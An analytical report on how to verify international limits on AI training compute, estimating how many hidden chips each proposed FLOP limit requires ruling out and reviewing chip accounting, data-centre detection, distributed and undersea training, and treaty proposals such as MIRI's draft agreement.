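Arms control has long used ratios. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, fixed the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan at 5:5:3. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither may hold more than 110 per cent of the other's compute, and each proves that it has 10 million H100-equivalents. Each must then rule out that the other is hiding more than one million. Checking that a country complies requires an upper bound on its own chips but only a proven minimum for its rival's, because any chips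 the rival hides make the country's relative holding smaller.

Tolerating one million hidden chips would make verification far easier, but those chips could perform about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A limit on the ratio between two rivals' compute can stop one from gaining a large lead while still allowing either to train a dangerous model.

### From a FLOP limit to a number of chips

To verify a ban on large runs, inspectors need to know how many hidden chips could carry out a forbidden run. The conversion is a single division:

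hidden chips = FLOP limit / (speed × utilisation × time)

Speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves, and time is the length of the run in seconds. An H100-equivalent with a speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds), so a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 800 chips.

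Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they compared specify a limit on training. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre proposes 10^27, as do Miotti and colleagues in *A Narrow Path* (2025), according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The fourth is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten list its limit as a strict 10^25, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

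| Limit on one run | Chips for a 3-month run | Chips for a 1-year run | Chips for a 2-year run | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 80 | 40 | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 800 | 400 | Al Ramiah and colleagues (as an example) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | None of the four |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre |

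Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 80 chips cost $2.5 million. They fit into ten ordinary servers and draw about 80 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect. 80,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion and draw about 80 megawatts. Verifying the strictest of these limits is therefore a very different task from verifying the loosest, even though the two treaties might differ only in one exponent.

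The table's chip counts also depend on its assumptions about number format and utilisation. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here, and some developers now train with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation, which lets 16 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, compared with about five years under the table's assumptions. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so the faster figure is the right one for judging compliance with it. For a safe ceiling, a verifier should divide every chip count in the table by 2.5, which leaves 32 chips for a one-year run of 10^24 FLOP.

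A developer evading a training limit can use fewer chips by training for longer. However, a very long run may be obsolete before it ends, because someone who starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. For that reason, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the longest worthwhile run at about four and a half months today, and at about two years under an agreement that slowed progress. An agreement that succeeded in slowing progress would therefore be harder to verify. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the smallest number of hidden chips the verifier must rule out would fall from about 210 to about 40.

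Unexplained hours on monitored chips count towards the same total. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run takes about 700,000 chip-hours to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The monitored hall of 1,000 chips described earlier had 36,000 unexplained chip-hours a month, or 432,000 a year, which is over 60 per cent of that amount. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same hours would be less than 0.1 per cent of the amount needed.

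### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal sets the lowest of the four limits. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it as a draft in November 2025. They want to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would keep its own means of checking the other's compliance.

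The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without approval.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run at the site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden, apart from exceptions that a technical body may grant for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

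A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. People could keep using those models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these can be freely downloaded, so nobody could recall them, but governments could still try to prevent large modifications.

Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, under monitoring. Each country would have 120 days to find such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

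Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because very few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. A cluster just below the threshold would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider somewhat impractical. They already expect finding clusters of 16 to be a challenge, and a lower threshold would make the search harder. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

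The 16-chip registration threshold suits the main limit better than the limit on further training. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so someone could make a forbidden modification to an existing model on a cluster too small to require registration. To rule this out, the verifier would have to look for much smaller clusters or find evidence of the work itself, for example from an employee.

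Other proposals leave far more room between the registration threshold and the limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Aguirre would regulate clusters from 10^18 operations a second, or 1,000 H100s, while *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would start at 10^17, or 100 H100s. A single cluster just below Aguirre's threshold would take 80 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one just below the threshold in *A Narrow Path* would take 800. These margins look very safe as long as each cluster works alone.

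### Training across many small sites

Distributed training lets small clusters train a model together, even over ordinary internet connections. Each cluster trains on its own share of the data, and the clusters regularly combine their model updates.

According to a review that Ansari quotes, by 2025 startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, but it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the most advanced models. Ansari also cites Al Ramiah and colleagues, who warn that the usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training is now possible with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips. Ansari expects that, if the trend continues, big training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

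Distributed training makes cluster size the wrong unit for a ban on large runs. The 800 chips in the table could be at one site or spread across 50 sites with 16 chips each. A register of all clusters above 16 chips would limit the size of each hidden site, but not the number of hidden sites. The verifier has to bound the total compute that one developer could pool across sites.

How large a hidden training effort the missing chips could support depends on who owns them. A thousand hobbyists with four chips each have 4,000 chips, but they are not a hidden training effort unless they cooperate. A single ministry with 4,000 chips could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A verifier who knows only that 4,000 chips are missing has to assume that one owner has them all. Evidence that the chips are split among unconnected owners would lower the upper bound on the largest hidden effort, even if no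 chips were recovered.

When a training run is spread across sites that combine their work less often, each operation contributes less, so the run usually produces a weaker model than a single cluster would with the same number of FLOP. If the real concern is the model's capability, a cheat would therefore need more chips than the table gives. The inefficiency makes no difference under a strict FLOP limit, which counts the wasted operations too. A cautious verifier should make only a small allowance for it, since researchers keep reducing the waste.

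MIRI's draft already forbade pooling small clusters. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links between machines totaling more than 25 gigabits a second. Almost no home has a connection that fast. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that banning pooling does not ensure the ban can be enforced. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

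In April 2026, MIRI proposed that a cluster should also have to register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. A site normally has to keep a copy of the model in memory during training. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the computing threshold and still work on a large model.

The April post estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full study, published a month later, puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, with about the same increase in sites. Even at the lower figure, this small change in a definition is worthwhile, because few ordinary owners would have to register as a result.

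MIRI argues that every extra site requires more purchases and more technicians, any of whom might talk, and gives inspectors another chance to find a link to the rest of the network. It expects a large secret run to need tens of thousands of sites. This is persuasive for a frontier model, but much less so for a run that only just exceeds the draft's limit. In the table, a one-year run of 10^24 FLOP takes 80 chips, which would fill five sites of 16 chips each. Even if the memory criterion and the wasted compute raised that to fifty sites, a small organisation could staff them. The memory criterion makes cheating harder, but the upper bound still has to come from accounting for where the chips went.

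If detection proves too weak, governments could lower the registration line again. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, warns that this would make the search harder and more intrusive. At a line of four H100s, for example, inspectors would have to examine single servers in universities and small firms. Barnett mentions that governments could instead leave the search to intelligence agencies or have internet providers look for suspicious traffic, but notes that a competent adversary might evade the providers.

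### Better algorithms shrink the bound

A treaty can fix a limit in FLOP, but developers can do more within that limit as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The lower figure comes from a 2024 study of language models. The upper one matches a December 2025 analysis by MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. "Catch-up" progress means that developers need less compute to reproduce a capability that somebody has already reached.

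Suppose governments choose a limit of 10^27 FLOP because they believe that models beyond it would be dangerous. At first, they have to rule out a hidden effort of 80,000 chips running for a year. If they want to keep the same capability out of reach, that number shrinks as follows:

| Years after the limit was set | Chips to rule out if compute needs fall 3-fold a year | Chips to rule out if they fall 60-fold a year |
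|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 27,000 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 8,900 | 22 |
| 3 | 3,000 | Less than 1 |

Evidence that rules out 10,000 hidden chips would become inadequate in nearly two years at the slower rate and within about six months at the faster rate. This range is too wide to plan a treaty around a single number, but even at the slower rate, a fixed bound would become inadequate within the life of an ordinary agreement. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold.

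Faster chips add to the problem because a hidden cluster needs fewer of them. The table counts H100-equivalents, so if a new chip does the work of four H100s, an inspector who has to rule out 3,000 H100-equivalents is looking for only 750 chips.

Governments can lower the limit to compensate. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a standing panel of experts run a broad set of capability tests on new models and lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The new limit would include a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

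Lowering the training limit helps at monitored sites, where inspectors can enforce the new limit the next day, but it doesn't help them find hidden chips. The verifier must then rule out a smaller hidden effort with the same evidence, and if the limit keeps falling, that evidence will eventually be inadequate. In Barnett's extreme case, somebody could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and controlling compute would probably be infeasible.

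This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research on more efficient training, which is its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research but see no other way to keep any bound on hardware useful for more than a few years. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and expect this to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett notes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

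Algorithmic progress weakens bans and declaration lines because they use FLOP as a stand-in for danger. It weakens a compute cap in the same way if the cap is meant to keep dangerous models out of reach. A ratio holds up better, because if both rivals learn the same methods, their relative positions stay roughly the same. It fails only if one of them has better methods and keeps them secret, which counting chips would not reveal.

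### Are the limits too low?

A limit of 10^24 FLOP will seem too strict to many readers. A frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses 500 times as much, and would take 16 H100s about a thousand years even at the high chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume. MIRI itself says that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it. Governments could apparently allow much larger runs and unregistered clusters without approaching the danger, which would spare many harmless projects and make hidden efforts easier to search for.

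MIRI mainly replies that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error in predicting text falls as compute grows, but they cannot reliably infer from this what the model will be able to do. Those predictions also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right response is to brake hard.

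The limit also has to allow for delay. When MIRI explained its figures, it expected that an agreement might take effect one to two years later. In a 2026 conference version of the draft, Scher and colleagues add that models trained at the limit by then could be much more capable than those trained with the same compute today. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If compute needs have since fallen threefold a year, a developer could match it in December 2026 with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, well inside MIRI's limit of 10^24. On that assumption, the limit is not as far below the 2025 frontier as it first appears.

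Setting the limit too high would be much harder to correct than setting it too low. Governments can raise a limit that is too low, and in the meantime people can still use every model that existed before the agreement. But if somebody trains a dangerous model because the limit is too high, nobody may be able to prove that every copy has been deleted. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can also run on a few. From then on, governments would have to rule out hidden groups of a few chips, which is even harder than verifying MIRI's limit on training.

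These replies make a good case for caution, but they don't establish 10^24 in particular. The same uncertainty could justify 10^23 or 10^25, and MIRI calls its figures a best guess that negotiators should revisit. MIRI's argument also depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance far lower may reasonably object to giving up the benefits of larger models for decades.

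A stricter limit is also harder to verify, as MIRI acknowledges. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000, but MIRI decided not to give this much weight. At monitored sites, the lower limit still adds safety because inspectors can enforce it. At hidden sites, the limit that the verifier can confirm depends on how many hidden chips the evidence cannot rule out. If there could be as many as 8,000, a secret developer could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, whether the treaty sets the limit at 10^24 or 10^26.

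## How tightly undeclared compute can be bounded today

Public evidence today leaves room for a million or more hidden H100-equivalents, over a hundred times the 8,000 that could carry out a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP. A verifier can reduce that number in two ways. Production accounting subtracts the chips that inspectors have verified from those that factories have made, which limits the total hidden across all sites. Searching for buildings where hidden chips might be running limits the size of any single hidden site.

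### Counting chips from the factory

Production accounting is feasible because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point to two bottlenecks besides TSMC's hold on fabrication and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need. They judge that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore follow each new chip through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If this tracking failed, governments could halt production.

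The calculation is a subtraction, and every number in it can be wrong. An invented example shows how the errors add up:

| Entry | Best estimate | Error that could hide chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 20,000,000 | 200,000 more than recorded |
| Chips verified at monitored sites | 19,500,000 | 100,000 fewer than recorded |
| Chips scrapped | 300,000 | 50,000 fewer than recorded |
| Chips missing | 200,000 | 350,000 more than estimated |

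The best estimate is that 200,000 chips are missing, but the residual is 550,000 because the verifier has to allow for all three errors at once. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the ceiling might be nearer 430,000. A verifier who suspects fraud can't assume independence, because someone cheating would push every figure in the same direction.

The production count contributes the largest error because it covers the whole stock. A 1% error on 20 million chips is 200,000 chips, enough for about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Inspectors who read serial numbers at the factory should do much better. If they missed one chip in 10,000, the error would be only 2,000 chips. But nobody counted the existing chips this way, so a verifier has to estimate their number from sales.

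### What sales records account for

The fullest public reconstruction of who owns AI chips is *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI starts with the revenue that chip designers report, then divides the chips among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases.

Koopmanschap and Barten read Epoch AI's data as tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, whom Epoch AI counts as a group, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but the total matches the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates designers had sold by the end of 2025, so the number of physical chips will be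 different.

Most of the traced compute belongs to very large companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71 per cent of the world total. Inspectors could cover most of the stock by starting with these five companies.

The 4.5 million understates the remaining gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five chip designers: Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei from 2024. The older chips and smaller designers it omits add little to the world total, but they could matter under a strict limit. Designers also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Allowing one quarter for assembly and installation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million were operating at the end of 2025. The other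 four million would still have been awaiting assembly or installation, so a monitor in a data centre could not yet have detected them.

Smuggling leaves some chips recorded under owners who no longer have them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The ownership database's total for China excludes these chips.

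#### Knowing the owner is not monitoring the chip

A verifier who knows that Microsoft owns a chip still doesn't know which building it is in, who is renting it or what it is running. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives wide ranges for how much compute each leading developer uses. It estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. That range spans about 1.5 million, nearly twenty times the 80,000 chips needed for a year-long run of 10^27 FLOP.

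Less compute can be traced to a known site than to a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, or about three million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier search of public data that found more than 500 systems, an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Both projects looked only for large systems and had no legal powers. Inspectors who could demand customer lists and delivery addresses would find far more.

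Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the untraced 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This is a sensible guess, but nobody has done that work, and the high end of the smuggling estimate already exceeds a million. Until somebody does it, 4.5 million is the better figure for what remains unaccounted for, and even that assumes every named owner is honest. A government that suspected its rival of hiding chips inside a large national company could not count that company's chips as traced until its own inspectors had seen them.

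#### Checking one set of records against another

Customs records offer a second count that doesn't depend on what chip designers report. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips have to cross a border to reach their users. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where the chips go. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that, by this method, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Chips that China makes and uses at home never cross a border, so a verifier would need access to Chinese factories to count them.

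何 puts China's share at about 18 per cent by number of chips, which is higher than its share by computing power because China relies more on weaker chips. A treaty that counted chips would therefore attribute a larger share to China than one that counted computing power.

When two countries record the same trade, a mismatch between their records can reveal missing chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A comparison like this can show that the records are wrong and roughly by how much, but not where the servers are now.

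#### The total has probably doubled since

The 20.2 million figure is almost a year old. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, designers sold nearly 22 million more H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 42 million by the end of September.

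Recent shipments of Google's TPU chips suggest that growth has not slowed. Josh You calculates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. These were equivalent to two million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

Because the total has grown, a 1 per cent error in it now equals about 420,000 H100-equivalents, up from 200,000 at the end of 2025.

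### Searching for data centres

Another method is to search for buildings that could house undeclared compute. This needs no sales records, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first part of verification to fail as limits become stricter.

They expect that governments could keep known chips under control and bring new ones into monitored sites, even under a strict limit on training. Inspectors can watch each known chip separately and, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole site. They can track each new chip from the factory even if a violation takes only a few chips, although the cost rises as more actors become able to cheat. If the limit fell far enough, a small secret factory could make enough chips for a violation, but it would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

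Detection depends on how a site looks from outside, so it has no comparable fallback. The main sign is cooling, because almost all the electricity chips use becomes heat.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Industrial cooling on roughly ten times the scale of a 10,000-chip site |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a small building |
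| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents has unusual cooling for its size, because it fits into about 2,000 square metres and cooling towers usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 doesn't have this mismatch, because it draws too little power to justify cooling towers, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. A cluster of 100 uses cooling units of a kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

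Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built software to distinguish data centres from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. With so few small data centres, the sample provides little evidence of exactly where between 3 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail.

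A search needs a low false-positive rate as well as a high detection rate. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Analysts would have to use other evidence, such as building permits or aerial photographs, to rule these out. Aerial photographs show details of a few centimetres, but a state can refuse to allow flights over its territory.

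Electricity records are a second source of evidence, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. A utility would certainly notice a 10-megawatt customer, but it might not recognise the site as an AI data centre. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. A 100-kilowatt site would be one among millions of medium-sized customers. Obtaining the records also requires the utility's cooperation, and they omit sites that generate their own power. They are most useful in combination with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusually large amount of electricity.

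#### When the owner is hiding

All of these results concern data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most such sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they consider a site of 100,000 difficult to hide. A treaty verifier has to plan for concealment, so the smallest hidden site that a search can rule out is somewhere above 100,000 H100-equivalents.

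The evidence for both figures is thin. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, the 10,000 threshold rests on a single open study, by Clymer. That study shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites, and a verifier with access to their results might reasonably use a lower threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment is under-investigated, and they do not cover legal obstacles to a search or consumer graphics cards.

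The two methods are stronger together. A million missing chips would draw about 1,000 megawatts. If a search ruled out every site with more than 100,000 of these chips, their owner would have to spread them over at least ten sites. If it ruled out every site with more than 10,000, the owner would need at least a hundred sites, and each extra site would increase the risk of discovery.

### Data centres under the sea

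A satellite search of buildings would miss chips on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model using 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and whether anyone would notice.

Existing underwater data centres are small. Microsoft's sealed capsule, which ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, held 864 servers and drew 240 kilowatts. A Chinese company, Highlander, operates commercial modules off Hainan. The cluster in the study would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, over 600 times as much as Microsoft's capsule.

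Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable for an undersea cluster. Undersea cables already carry larger loads, and seawater is an excellent coolant. Maintenance would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Technicians on land often fix such faults by reseating a plug or cleaning a fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers in Microsoft's capsule failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but the optical links that training depends on would still fail. The operator would need a lot of spare equipment and would lose time.

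Searchers would have the best chance of finding such a project while it was under construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same skill with pressure hulls as the project would, and satellites can see their shipyards. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables needed. These ships carry transponders that report their positions, and radar satellites can help identify a ship that switches its transponder off. This surveillance cannot reveal a cable laid before it began, although later repair visits might reveal one.

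Once the cluster was running, it would be harder to find. Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometres, but the cluster's heat would usually change the surface temperature by less than natural variation does. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of its transformers from about 5 to 20 kilometres away, but the microphones would normally have to be inside the host state's territorial waters, and wind farms and ships hum at similar frequencies. Small underwater vehicles with sonar could confirm whether a cluster was there, because the whole cluster would cover only 2 to 9 hectares, but an agreement would have to give inspectors the right to use them.

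Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it much easier to hide chips on land, where technicians can reach them, than at sea. A verifier should therefore watch shipyards and cable ships, which is cheap, and spend most of its search budget on buildings.

### Informants and inspectors

People can reveal sites that instruments miss. A large data centre needs electricians, network engineers and researchers, and any of them might report it. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 87 per cent if 200 people know about the site, and 18 per cent if 20 do. Nobody has measured the real rate, which surely depends on rewards, protection and how harshly a state treats informants. But the example shows why human sources, like satellites, work less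 well on small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about permits and other public documents, which are fewer for smaller sites.

A report of undeclared compute is most valuable if it gives an address that inspectors have the right to visit, because they can then go in and count the chips. For underground sites, nearby sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm a suspicion, but their range is too short to search a whole country.

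Inspectors could also visit every known data centre above a certain size to check for undeclared AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the higher figures, fifty teams each inspecting one site a week would need about six months for the larger sites and more than eleven years for all of them. They would still miss any cluster in a building that nobody had listed as a data centre.

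### The AI 2040 estimates

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the most explicit forecast of what a serious effort could achieve. The scenario recommends a deal between the United States and China, set in 2029, under which the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them into data centres that each side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, reports an estimate that the governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

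The project also estimated how much compute China could divert, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the diversion later. The 80 per cent range was 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the scenario's world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. The 1.5 per cent of chips left unlocated would be three million, twice the median and slightly above the top of the range, so it is better read as a cautious ceiling than as a best guess.

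These numbers assume that American officials carry out the plan competently, that China starts diverting chips only one year before the deal, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of the diversion. If China started earlier, it would have more time to divert chips, including chips that no inspector had yet begun to track. The estimate comes from a model built on judgement, and members of the team had differing intuitions about it. Present evidence is also far short of 98.5 per cent, since public records give an owner for about 78 per cent of the stock and a site for about 15 per cent.

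The range for diversion is a share of the world's compute, so it can also look misleadingly small when one country holds the diverted chips. If China had 10 per cent of the world total, as the import data suggest for recent years, a secret Chinese project with 1.5 per cent of the world total would have 15 per cent of China's compute. Inspectors would then see only 85 per cent of China's compute, whereas Astral Codex Ten infers that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under inspection.

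### Which limits the evidence could support

At the earlier rate of 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year for each H100-equivalent, hidden chips could carry out the following amounts of training:

| Possible hidden H100-equivalents | Basis for the figure | Training in one year | Proposed limits it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Satellite search, if nobody conceals a site and all hidden chips are in one place | 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 |
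| 100,000 | Upper end of the concealed sites that a search cannot rule out, if there is only one | 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP | None |
| 1 million | Koopmanschap and Barten's expectation after further tracing | 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP | None |
| 1.5 million | AI 2040's median for a deal in 2029 | 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP | None |
| 4.5 million | Stock not traced to a named company at the end of 2025 | 5.6 × 10^28 FLOP | None |

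Only the top row supports any of the four proposed limits on training, and no treaty could rely on its assumptions, because a cheat would conceal the site and could link several sites to train one model. Even the loosest proposal, 10^27 FLOP, requires the verifier to rule out 80,000 chips working together for a year. Public evidence falls short of that by a factor of at least twelve, and by more than fifty if the verifier subtracts only the chips Epoch AI has traced.

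The limits that current evidence could support would hardly restrict anyone. With a residual of one million, a limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would be safe, or about 4 × 10^28 if the verifier allows for training with 8-bit numbers. With a residual of 4.5 million and the same allowance, the limit would have to be about 1.5 × 10^29, which is 300 times a frontier run of 5 × 10^26.

A limit on the ratio between rivals' compute is closer to being verifiable. In the earlier example, where each side has 10 million proven H100-equivalents, a limit of 110 per cent would only just be verifiable if Koopmanschap and Barten are right about further tracing. A limit of 150 per cent would already be verifiable, because it allows for five million hidden H100-equivalents and the untraced stock is 4.5 million. However, each country would first have to let the other inspect its 10 million, and the untraced stock has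 probably grown since the end of 2025.

The world stock is about 42 million chips. A verifier must account for all but 0.2 per cent of them to support a limit of 10^27 FLOP, and all but 0.02 per cent to support a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A search that located 98.5 per cent of them would not be enough for either limit.

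## How much doubt an agreement can accept

Current evidence cannot show that nobody is secretly exceeding any of the proposed training limits. This would rule out a treaty that required proof that nothing was hidden, but arms control agreements have rarely required it. The Congressional Research Service (2011) told the US Congress in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that no treaty is fully verifiable. Governments have instead asked how large a violation could escape notice, and whether they would discover it in time to respond.

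### Violations that matter, found in time

In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax and asked for "effective" verification, which would also detect militarily insignificant violations, because a rival that broke the rules at will could do political damage.

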